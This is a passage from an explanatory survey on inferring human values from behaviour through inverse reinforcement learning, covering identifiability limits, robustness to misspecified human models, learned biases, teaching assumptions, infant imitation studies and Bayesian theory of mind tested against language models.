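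Choices can't always reveal that the assumption is wrong. Suppose a man thinks his wife has a 50% chance of surviving an operation, and money would be worth half as much to him without her. He will bet exactly like someone who values money equally in both cases and thinks she has a two-in-three chance of surviving.

Tsakas's solution is to add a related fact that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose the paralysed man joins a drug trial, and his wife knows he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which he took. So when she bets on his treatment in the case where he recovers, money is worth the same to her whether he took the drug or the placebo. The same is true of her bets in the case where he stays paralysed.

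For instance, these bets might show that she would give a 75% probability to his having had the drug if he recovered, and a one-in-three probability if he didn't. Since the overall probability is 50%,

0.5 = 0.75q + (1 − q) / 3

which gives q = 0.4. From this, Bayes' rule gives the belief she would hold if there were no drug, which is that he has a 20% chance of recovering.

The method works only if she thinks the drug affects her husband's chances. It also assumes she doesn't care about the treatment itself, which would be false if the drug had unpleasant side effects. Tsakas argues that this assumption is easier to defend than assuming she doesn't care about his health.

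Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that choices can't reveal. One method is to ask people to compare hypothetical outcomes, such as having $50 after an operation has succeeded and having $50 after it has failed. People can say which they would prefer, even though nobody can offer them the choice.

### Behaviour in more situations

Another reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that the learner should watch the person in more situations. If a walker passes café A and goes to café B, he may prefer B or may think A is closed. With an "open" sign outside A, he would still go to B if he preferred it, but would switch to A if he had only thought it was closed. But the learner can draw this conclusion only by assuming that people go where they expect to be better off. An anti-rational walker, who goes where he expects to be worse off, would also switch to A after seeing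 the sign if he hated it. Pairing the opposite values with anti-rational choice fits the person's behaviour in every situation, so watching more situations can't rule it out without that assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his were even stronger. She matches his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help to tell which, provided she then acts on what she wants.

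Examining how Alice decides would also help, because it would show whether she calculates her chances from the cards or judges them from Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with two short computer programs that stand in for Alice. To do the same with a human brain, researchers would first have to find out which parts represent the cards, the odds and Bob.

If the learner already knows the planner, varied situations are much more useful. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains what stays uncertain when an expert acts in only one environment. Replacing the reward function r with

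r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)]

leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. Here Φ gives each state any number one likes, γ is the discount factor, and E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the possible next states. It is as if the expert received a payment of Φ(s) in each state and paid in advance for the next one. After discounting, each charge cancels the next payment on average. Only the payment for the starting state remains, and no action can affect it.

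The cancellation depends on the dynamics, so it can fail in an environment where actions have different effects. According to Rawat and Rust, two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. The learner still has to know what the person believes about the dynamics of each environment.

Even when the learner knows how a person plans, the person's behaviour may not reveal enough about their values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if a person discounts hyperbolically, like the doughnut eater, IRL generally can't infer enough about their rewards to identify the best policy.

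### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could discover a person's biases from data. They accepted that this was impossible without any assumptions, so they assumed that people plan the same way in similar tasks. In one version they also assumed that the learner knows what the person wants in some tasks, and in another that the person is close to optimal.

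They used a neural network as the planner. When some rewards were known, they trained the network to produce the demonstrator's behaviour from those rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in the other tasks. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

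The simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six types. One had no bias, one planned only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would go as expected, and one was underconfident. The other two discounted future rewards hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight. Each type also had a version that made random errors, making twelve in all.

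The table shows what share of the maximum reward the learner could earn by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred. The last column shows how often it correctly predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

| How the learner gets its planner | Reward, average of all 12 | Reward, unbiased demonstrator | Moves predicted, unbiased demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
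| Assumes Boltzmann errors | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Starts with perfect planning, then learns | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Assumes perfect planning, calculated without a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. Most of the advantage over assuming perfect planning came from demonstrators that made random errors. Without those errors, the learner that calculated perfect planning exactly earned 87.5% with the short-sighted demonstrator and at least 96% with every other. Although it ignored the biases, it did better than both learned planners in all six cases. The network's inaccuracy therefore lowered performance more than ignoring the biases did.

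This was a fairly mild test of systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner that assumes perfect planning can still do well if the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square. They also note that they didn't test real people, who probably have different biases in different tasks.

The learner with no starting assumption shows that the theorem matters in practice. It predicted the unbiased demonstrator's moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact calculation predicted the fewest moves correctly but recovered the most useful rewards. Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult for any method, but this doesn't explain why the methods rank so differently on prediction and on the usefulness of their rewards.

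*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on many tasks with known rewards so that it can infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum reward for every type of demonstrator. In a robot simulator, it inferred that an object should be moved to a goal from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

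The method also worked when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, because the network could learn how the wrong place related to the right one. With enough examples in which the rewards were known, even an anti-rational person would be no harder to interpret than a rational one.

But the learner must see the same kind of behaviour in training and in use, and somebody has to supply the rewards. In experiments with people, this usually means giving them a goal, as Reddy and colleagues did with the game Lunar Lander. Researchers can't assign someone a view of what makes a good career the way they can tell them where to land a spacecraft. The learner also has to assume that people pursue their own goals the same way they pursue assigned ones.

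### Good predictions and wrong values

Shah and colleagues' results support Steinhardt and Evans's warning that the model that best predicts a person's behaviour may be wrong about the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans illustrated this with an example in which 99 boring days come before an important goal.

Steinhardt and Evans consider it a reasonable objection that a model with the right goal would predict finer details better, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. But they point to the history of language modelling, where models built on the tree structure that linguistic theory gives to sentences predicted text less well than models that mostly ignored it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner might focus on the predictions most closely tied to values, instead of aiming for average accuracy.

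The data can also leave out the goal. A website may record that a student reads course notes every day, but not that they passed the exam and got an internship as a result. The student would then seem to value reading the notes for its own sake.

Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would not find the true values of Bob, the long-term smoker, even with data from an infinite series of random hypothetical scenarios.

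### Evidence from outside the behaviour

A record of what someone saw can correct the learner's assumptions about what that person believed. But for the walker who was sure café A was closed, this only brings the estimate back to 50% and doesn't show which café they like. The same problem can arise with evaluators. Even with an exact model of their beliefs, a learner couldn't infer what they thought of hidden error messages.

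The learner could also ask the walker, and might learn more from a single answer, such as "I thought it was closed", than from a hundred recorded walks. But speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. An anti-rational person might consistently say the opposite of what they think, so the learner has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

People may also not know exactly what they want. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* describes someone who tells an AI that what they really want is money, and confirms it when asked. If the AI takes this as a complete answer, it will sacrifice everything else for money. The essay suggests that the AI should instead ask about cases that separate money from what usually comes with it, such as being rich but despised and unable to buy anything.

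Psychology can supply assumptions about common errors, such as procrastination. These assumptions narrow the range of planners without requiring the learner to know anyone's goals in advance. The table shows what each kind of evidence can separate and what the learner still has to assume.

| Evidence | What it can separate | What the learner still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in varied situations | Preferring B from thinking that A is closed | People choose what they expect to be better |
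| A record of what the person saw | Rejecting an option from not knowing about it | People take in and remember what they see |
| Tasks with known rewards | A consistent bias from a preference | People pursue their own goals as they pursue assigned ones |
| Bets on a related fact | Thinking an outcome unlikely from valuing money less if it happens | The related fact doesn't matter to the person in itself |
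| What the person says | A false belief from an unusual taste | People are sincere and know their own minds |
| Findings from psychology | Procrastination from not caring | The finding applies to this person, and the behaviour is an error |

### Which assumptions are value judgements

Some of these assumptions concern facts that researchers can check, such as whether people remember what they saw or whether they plan differently for goals they have been given. These tests will rely on their own assumptions, but those may be much less controversial than the ones they replace.

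Calling behaviour an error is partly a value judgement, because it requires a standard for what the person should have done. The standard is easy to agree on for the walker, who would presumably want to know that café A was open. Shah and colleagues' assumption that people are close to optimal is harder to apply to Bob. Under that assumption, he values smoking if optimal behaviour means following his strongest and most stable tendencies, but probably doesn't if it means doing what he would choose without his addiction.

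Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to rely on the choices people make after enough reflection, perhaps with expert advice or a trial period. A learner could then predict those choices instead of everyday behaviour. The learner would have a clearer target, but someone has to decide that reflective choices should count for more than impulsive ones, and how much reflection is enough.

People's considered views can also depend on which arguments they hear. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A learner that recorded their views before and after the argument would still need a reason to treat one set as closer to what they wanted.

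## How wrong are the inferred values when the model of the person is slightly wrong?

Some of a learner's assumptions about a person will always be slightly wrong. If small errors in the assumptions caused only small errors in the inferred values, designers could tolerate them and improve their models over time. Some theorems show that an arbitrarily small error about a person can leave the inferred values almost unrelated to the true ones. Others show that, under certain conditions, the error in the values shrinks as the error in the model shrinks. These results can both be true because the first kind of theorem covers every reward function a person could have, including very strange ones, while the second assumes that behaviour is enough to determine the values.

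### What it means to tolerate an error

The pessimistic results start from a definition that Skalse and Abate (2023) give in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let f be the behavioural model the learner assumes and g the way the person really behaves. Each turns a reward function into a policy. A person with reward function R follows the policy g(R), and a learner with unlimited data settles on some R′ that explains this policy, so f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to the error if, for every R and R′,

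f(R′) = g(R) implies R′ ≡ R

where ≡ means "equivalent for the purpose at hand". The model must also pass this test when it is correct, and the person must never behave in a way that the model can't explain.

Skalse and Abate define equivalence between R′ and R according to what the learner has to do. If it only has to find the best policy, R′ and R are equivalent when they have the same optimal policies. If it also has to compare worse policies, they are equivalent only when they rank all policies in the same order.

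For example, a walker might like cafés A, B and C in that order but visit them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time, because B is easy to overlook. A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula would be right to rank A first but wrong to rank C above B. While A is open, the learner would still recommend the best café, but if A closed, it would recommend C instead of B.

The table shows which errors three common models are robust to. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that people value reward but also keep their behaviour as random as they can. Skalse and Abate suggest that the model can describe someone who takes a slow direct train because a faster route would go badly wrong if they missed a connection.

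| Model | If only the best policy matters | If the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No errors | No errors, and even a correct model can't recover the ranking |
| Boltzmann | Any error, if the person chooses the best action most often in every situation and every other action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some errors, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

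A wrong β does no harm here because it only multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor. This result assumes unlimited data and a learner that can rescale rewards freely, so overestimating β can still do harm in practice.

### A small error about the ground

None of the three models tolerates any error about the dynamics or about how steeply the person discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* with a grid whose opposite edges join up, so that someone can keep moving in one direction forever. In a version with invented numbers, Ana and Ben both believe that the ground is slippery. They think that trying to go right is equally likely to move them right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and that the other directions work the same way. In fact the ground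 is stable, and they would always move in the direction they chose.

| Move | Reward for Ana | Reward for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Ana and Ben both expect an average reward of 1 from trying to go right. For Ben, this is because (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. Both expect −1 from trying to go left and 0 from trying to go up or down, so they make the same choices. A learner that assumes they know the ground is stable infers that both like going right. It is correct about Ana, but on stable ground Ben loses 1 with every step to the right and would gain 1 with every step to the left. As long as they both think the ground is slippery, the learner can't distinguish them by observing more of their choices.

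However small the error about the ground, some reward function will mislead the learner, but the smaller the error, the stranger the person that function describes. If Ben thinks the chance of slipping is p, he still expects an average of 1 from trying to go right when he values a diagonal move to the right at (2 − p) / p. This is 19 when p is 10% and 199 when p is 1%. At 1%, Ben mildly dislikes going right and enjoys slipping diagonally about 200 times as strongly as he dislikes going right.

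An error about discounting has a similar effect. Suppose a change to the reward function adds 95 to the first step of a detour and subtracts 100 from the next. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 has no reason to change their route, because 0.95 · 100 = 95. With a discount factor of 0.90, the same change makes the detour more attractive by 5. If the discount factors differed by only 0.001, the rewards would have to be about 5,000 to produce the same gain.

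### Measuring how far off the values are

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that if the discount rate and dynamics were nearly right, the inferred reward function would lead to similar policies. They couldn't test this with their definition, which only covers whether two reward functions are equivalent. The 2024 paper therefore measures how far apart two reward functions are.

To compare two reward functions, Skalse and Abate first remove everything that can't affect the ranking of policies, then rescale what remains to a standard size. Without rescaling, two people with opposite preferences could seem almost identical. For example, if two cafés are worth 0.01 and 0 to one person and 0 and 0.01 to another, the numbers are almost the same. After these steps, half the straight-line distance between the two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1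 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, which means they are roughly unrelated. The distance also puts an upper limit on the harm from acting on the wrong reward function, as a share of the largest possible loss.

By this measure, even a tiny error about the discount rate or dynamics means the inferred reward function is no longer guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. The result for discounting requires only that actions affect what happens next. The result for dynamics holds even if the learner is wrong about only one action in one situation.

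A third result matters less than the first two, though it looks just as bad. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model's predictions change smoothly with the rewards, as the Boltzmann formula's do, a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose two cafés are worth 100.01 and 100 to a walker whose β is 1. The walker chooses the better one 50.25% of the time, so if that rate fell by half a percentage point, the learner would rank the other one higher. The distance between the two rankings is 1, but the walker loses only 0.01 per visit from the mistake.

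Skalse and Abate also give an exact condition for when the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models keep the error below a chosen limit. The person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone whose values are within that limit of their own. A person who slightly overrates one café in every situation could satisfy this. The condition is hard to check because it refers to the values the learner is trying to find.

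Schwarzer and colleagues summarise the earlier paper as showing that a wrong model almost always produces incorrect rewards. That goes further than the theorems, which are about guarantees. A single pair of reward functions like Ana's and Ben's is enough to break a guarantee, even if the learner would be right about nearly everyone else. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest studying only the reward functions that people are likely to have. It is hard to make sure the true one is among them.

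### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a pessimistic result. In their example, a person chooses a setting between 0 and 1. A number θ describes the person's taste, and is near 0 if they like low settings and near 1 if they like high ones. The learner sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1.

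But θ could be near 0 if the person has a bias towards a very narrow band of settings around 1. Suppose they are a billion times more likely to choose a setting in that band than the Boltzmann formula predicts. If the band is a trillionth wide, they still choose a setting in it less than one time in a thousand, so the formula is almost exactly right about their behaviour. But the learner's estimate of θ is about as wrong as it can be. Hong and colleagues prove that one can invent such a person for any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions.

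They think the construction is unlikely to matter in practice, because it places the bias exactly on the actions the learner happened to record. A thousand choices by the person in the example would mostly reflect their preference for low settings.

Their positive result limits the average error over the data a person would really produce:

E[(θ̃ − θ*)²] ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here θ* is the true value and θ̃ the inferred one. D is the error in the behavioural model, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and predicted choice probabilities, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how quickly the model's fit to behaviour gets worse as θ moves away from its best value.

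With unlimited data, the learner picks the value θ̃ that gives the best fit. The fit at the true value θ* is worse than perfect by D, so it can't be worse than the fit at θ̃ by more than D. But moving from θ̃ to θ* must worsen the fit by at least (c / 2) · (θ̃ − θ*)², so the squared error can't exceed 2D / c. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.02, the typical error is at most about 0.28. Halving this limit would require D to fall to a quarter of its size, because 2D / c limits the squared error.

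The result assumes that only one value of θ fits the data best and that c is above zero. The second condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that as θ rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. This can fail in simple settings, even though it sounds natural that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

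### Why both results can be right

The example of Ana and Ben doesn't meet these conditions. They behave identically, so the correct model fits equally well with either person's rewards, which makes c zero. The optimistic theorem therefore rules out by assumption the ambiguity that the pessimistic ones depend on. Skalse and Abate object that real problems nearly always have several reward functions that fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds.

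The theorems also start from different kinds of error. D measures errors about behaviour, while Skalse and Abate's examples involve errors about beliefs or discounting. Ben's belief that he has a 1% chance of slipping is nearly correct, but it makes him go right instead of left, so a learner that overlooks the belief is completely wrong about his behaviour.

Hong and colleagues connect the two kinds of error with a further limit. If the person is wrong about the dynamics by at most Δ, measured as the sum of the differences between the true and believed probabilities, then

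D ≤ 2 · n · Rmax · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where n is the number of actions, Rmax the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. This limit grows with the size of the rewards, which is why a nearly correct belief gives no protection when someone cares 199 times as much about slipping as about walking.

The limit is also very loose for long tasks. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a 1% error about slipping gives a Δ of 0.02 and limits D to 16, which would allow a model to give the person's typical choice a probability of about one in nine million. The theorem shows that better models of beliefs tighten the limit, but not that today's models are good enough.

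Observing people under different dynamics is one way to get closer to the conditions for the optimistic result. On ground they know to be stable, for example, Ana goes right and Ben goes left. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) develops this idea. Its algorithm first collects an expert's demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then requests more where they are expected to be most informative. In simulations, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to infer rewards that worked equally well across the available dynamics.

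Villin and colleagues prove that when the expert is flawed, the learner's loss includes an extra term proportional to the expert's own loss, which no number of demonstrations can remove. This penalty is much milder than those in the pessimistic theorems. But the proof covers only experts who behave in every environment as if they had the same slightly different rewards, so it doesn't apply to someone who understands stable ground but is wrong about ice.

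### Simulated biases and ten real players

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases cause errors more like those in their positive result or those in their invented worst case. Simulated people crossed grids with lava to reach a goal worth 3, or stopped earlier at a safer place worth 1. Their moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and stopped too soon. The learner estimated the value of the goal on the assumption that they had neither bias.

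In all three grids, small errors about behaviour led to small errors in the estimate. The same was true in versions of the game Lunar Lander where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position by watching simulated players who misjudged the engines' power or hadn't finished learning to play.

The researchers then collected play from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers gave the learner a series of models, from one that assumed nearly perfect play to one that matched the imitation exactly. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the model got closer to the imitation, with no sudden large errors.

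These tests give some evidence that the worst cases are rare, but they are easier than most real problems. The learner estimated a single number each time, and one number can hardly describe a reward function like Ben's. One program represented the ten people, and the models moved directly towards the right answer. A designer who corrects one mistaken assumption at a time may not make such steady progress.

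### Assuming that the person is teaching

When a designer has to choose between two imperfect assumptions, it helps to know which does less harm if wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether a learner should assume that a person is trying to teach it or just doing a task.

In one example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and is trying to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. A person who doesn't mind people walking on the grass uses each surface half the time if they aren't teaching the robot, but always walks on the grass if they are, to show that it's allowed. If the robot sees the person on the pavement and starts with equal priors, it gives a 67% probability that the grass is off limits if it assumes the person isn't teaching, and 100% if it assumes they are. Wrongly assuming that the person isn't teaching therefore leaves the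 robot less confident than it should be in a correct conclusion. Wrongly assuming that they are teaching may make it certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever the person and the learner share the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the inference. From best to worst, the combinations are:

| Is the person teaching? | Does the learner assume teaching? |
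|---|---|
| Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No |
| No | No |
| No | Yes |

Each combination does at least as well as the one below it. The top row ranks above the second because a learner does best with a teacher when it assumes the person is teaching. The second ranks above the third because a learner that doesn't expect teaching does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching. The bottom row ranks last because a learner does best with someone who isn't teaching when it doesn't assume that they are.

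They checked this on routes that 60 people had taken through coloured grids. Some had been told that a learner would see their route. Wrongly assuming that people were teaching was again worse than wrongly assuming that they weren't. But even when people were trying to teach, the learner that assumed they were did slightly worse than the one that didn't, although the difference could be due to chance. The teaching model fit better than the ordinary model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In simulations, this mixture of people cut the accuracy of the learner that assumed teaching to 90% and hardly affected the other learner, which explains only part of the result.

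Giving the learner a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help it infer their values. Milli and Dragan show why with nine invented observations. One model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but it gives the true values a probability of 12.5%, while the worse predictor gives them 14.8%. Inference depends on how a model's predictions differ between people with different values, and a model can predict well on average while getting those differences wrong.

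### Biases that reveal more than rational choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compare how much ignoring a bias harms inference with how much modelling it correctly helps. They simulated people with biases such as noisy choices, short-sightedness, excessive optimism and overconfidence in their control over events. In small random environments, an AI with a correct model of the bias could infer values better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This was true of every type of bias, at some strength, except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

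As with the beginner choosing between fruit, a mistake can make people with different values act differently. In a driving simulator, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever speed the driver preferred. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. After watching the far-sighted driver, the learner typically assigned the right reward function a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing among the four possibilities, compared with about 50% after watching the short-sighted driver.

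This benefit depends on knowing about the bias. When the learner used the Boltzmann formula for people with other biases, its conclusions were often worse than its prior, so it would have done better to ignore the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a large one, and the learner infers that the two are worth nearly the same.

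Chan and colleagues found that a rough model was often enough to avoid most of this harm. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that used the Boltzmann formula, and so did one that knew the person was short-sighted but was wrong about how. The learner still needed a precise model to benefit from the extra information.

The harm looks larger here than in Shah and colleagues' grids, where a learner that ignored biases often earned nearly the maximum reward. Much of the difference probably comes from what each paper measured. Shah and colleagues measured how well the learner acted, and a learner can find the best route even when it is confidently wrong about what each square is worth. Chan and colleagues measured the probability the learner gave to the exact reward function, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

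### What a designer can check

Whether the inferred rewards are accurate enough depends first on where the learner will use them. Skalse and Abate show that if the behavioural model is correct, the remaining ambiguity about the rewards does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. They also show that none of the standard models guarantees that the rewards will carry over to a new environment.

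A designer can then repeat the inference with slightly different assumptions about discounting, dynamics and bias, and compare the actions each result recommends. In the detour example, the change to the rewards makes the detour more attractive by 1 with a discount factor of 0.94 and less attractive by 1 with 0.96. If a recommendation reverses within the range of plausible assumptions, the data aren't enough to settle it. Very large rewards that nearly cancel out, or that depend on events the person hardly ever experiences, are another warning sign, because the worst cases rely on them.

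If researchers can assign people a goal, they can test whether the learner recovers it and whether the learner does better than one that ignores the data and relies on its prior.

These tests are needed even when the error bars are narrow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error from finite data and imperfect fitting, but only if the behavioural model is right. If the model is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's. Repeating the inference with other assumptions can also miss an error that all of them share.

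## How do people tell ignorance from choice, and can language models do the same?

People often judge whether someone acted out of ignorance or choice. If a friend walked past a good café, most of us would wonder whether she knew it was open before deciding that she disliked it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions that make such judgements possible, and a learner with the same assumptions could avoid many mistakes. Psychologists have studied how early this ability appears and how it might work. More recently, researchers have tested whether language models have learned it from human writing.

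### The adult with no free hands

In 2002, the psychologists Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested whether 14-month-old infants take an adult's options into account. The infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that a week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free copied the head movement, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

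Gergely and colleagues proposed that the infants considered what else the adult could have done. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free presumably has a reason, so the movement is worth copying. An adult whose hands are full has no such choice, just as a commuter without a car doesn't show whether he would rather drive by taking the train.

Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first got much the same result. Ten of 14 infants copied the movement when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when they were not. But the researchers suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants. For a third group, the adult was already wrapped in the blanket during a five-minute warm-up, so the infants could get used to it. These infants had even more evidence that she couldn't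 use her hands, yet 11 of 15 copied her. For a fourth group, the adult's hands were free, but she put two red smiley faces on the table. Eight of 15 copied her, which is too close to both original results to rule out chance.

Another explanation is that infants copy movements that match their own posture. They put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they bend forward, as the adult did when her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) dispute the evidence for this in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. The explanation also doesn't show why infants who were used to the blanket copied an adult whose hands were under it.

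Heimann and colleagues found no significant difference between visible and covered hands in two experiments with 63 children in all. Their adult gave no sign of being cold, so the children may not have understood why she was holding the blanket, and in one experiment only ten children saw her hands. These null results are therefore less of a problem for the original explanation than the results from infants who got used to the blanket. The lamp experiments don't give strong evidence that infants reason about what an adult could have done.

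A different experiment gives better evidence that infants distinguish unwillingness from inability. In *Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), an adult handed toys to infants but sometimes failed to deliver them, either because she was unwilling, and teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself, or because she was unable, for instance when she dropped it by accident. Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience with the unwilling adult, by reaching or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the two apart. The infants went without the toy in both cases, so the older ones were responding to something other than the outcome. They may have recognised what the adult wanted, but teasing and dropping also look different, and the infants might have reacted to that alone.

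### Working backwards from a detour

Bayesian theory of mind is a mathematical account of how people infer what is in someone else's mind. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, build on a version that Baker and colleagues published in 2017. It treats behaviour as the end of a chain. What a person sees changes what they believe, their beliefs and goals together lead to a plan, and the plan leads to actions. The observer sees the actions and some of the surroundings, and works backwards:

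P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) · P(belief | what the person saw) · P(goal)

Evans and colleagues' learner used the same kind of reasoning in the restaurant town. The middle term connects beliefs to perception, so the observer can use facts about who could see what.

Suppose a woman is standing outside café A, which is open. A coffee van sometimes parks in a space she can't see around the corner. She walks round to look, finds the space empty, and comes back to A.

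Suppose coffee at A is worth 2 to her and the detour subtracts 1. The observer doesn't know whether she values the van's coffee at 5 or 0, or whether she thought the chance of finding the van was 90% or 10%. The observer at first considers the four combinations equally likely. If she values the van's coffee at 5 and is 90% sure of finding it, the detour is worth 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · 2 − 1 = 3.7, compared with 2 for going straight into A. The table uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 2.

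| Worth of the van's coffee | Her estimate of the chance that the van is there | Value of the detour | Probability that she takes it | Observer's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 3.7 | 97% | 69% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.3 | 20% | 14% |
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 12% | 8.5% |
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 12% | 8.5% |

The observer now thinks there is an 83% probability that she prefers the van, although she bought coffee only at A. Her return to A doesn't change this probability, because A was the only option left by then.

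An observer who assumes she knew the space was empty learns nothing from the detour about whether she prefers the van. If she knew, the detour would be worth 1 to her whatever she thought of the van, so the probability that she prefers it stays at 50% and the walk looks like a random error. If the space were visible from the café door, she would have known it was empty, and the observer would be right to leave the probability at 50%. The observer would then have to consider other explanations for the detour, such as that she likes walking.

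### Judging what a player believes

Ying and colleagues tested how well such a model matches people's judgements. They used mazes like those in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' study, in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, but put some of the keys in boxes. The player didn't necessarily know which box held which key. One group of people watched the player move and wrote sentences about what the player believed. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated how likely some of those sentences were to be true of the player's current or initial beliefs.

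The researchers' system, LaBToM, uses a language model to translate each sentence into a statement about probabilities. For example, "might" means the player gives something a probability of at least 20%, and "must" means at least 95%. The system then uses Bayesian theory of mind to calculate how well the player's movements support the statement.

In one maze, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty, and heads back towards box 3 without trying box 1. Both people and LaBToM infer that the player thinks a red key is more likely to be in box 3 than in box 1. They also rate it less likely than before that the player initially believed box 3 was empty. The player may have walked away from it only because box 2 seemed a better place to look first.

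The table shows how closely each method's ratings followed people's, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Method | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 |
| LaBToM, if the player can't plan to fetch keys | 0.40 |
| LaBToM, if the player already knows where the keys are | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version), best prompt | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 |

The third row gives the result for the usual assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, that the person knows the facts. Its score was bound to be low because many of the sentences were about doubts and mistakes. The low score shows that people don't make this assumption when they watch someone search, but it doesn't measure how much the assumption would distort an inferred goal.

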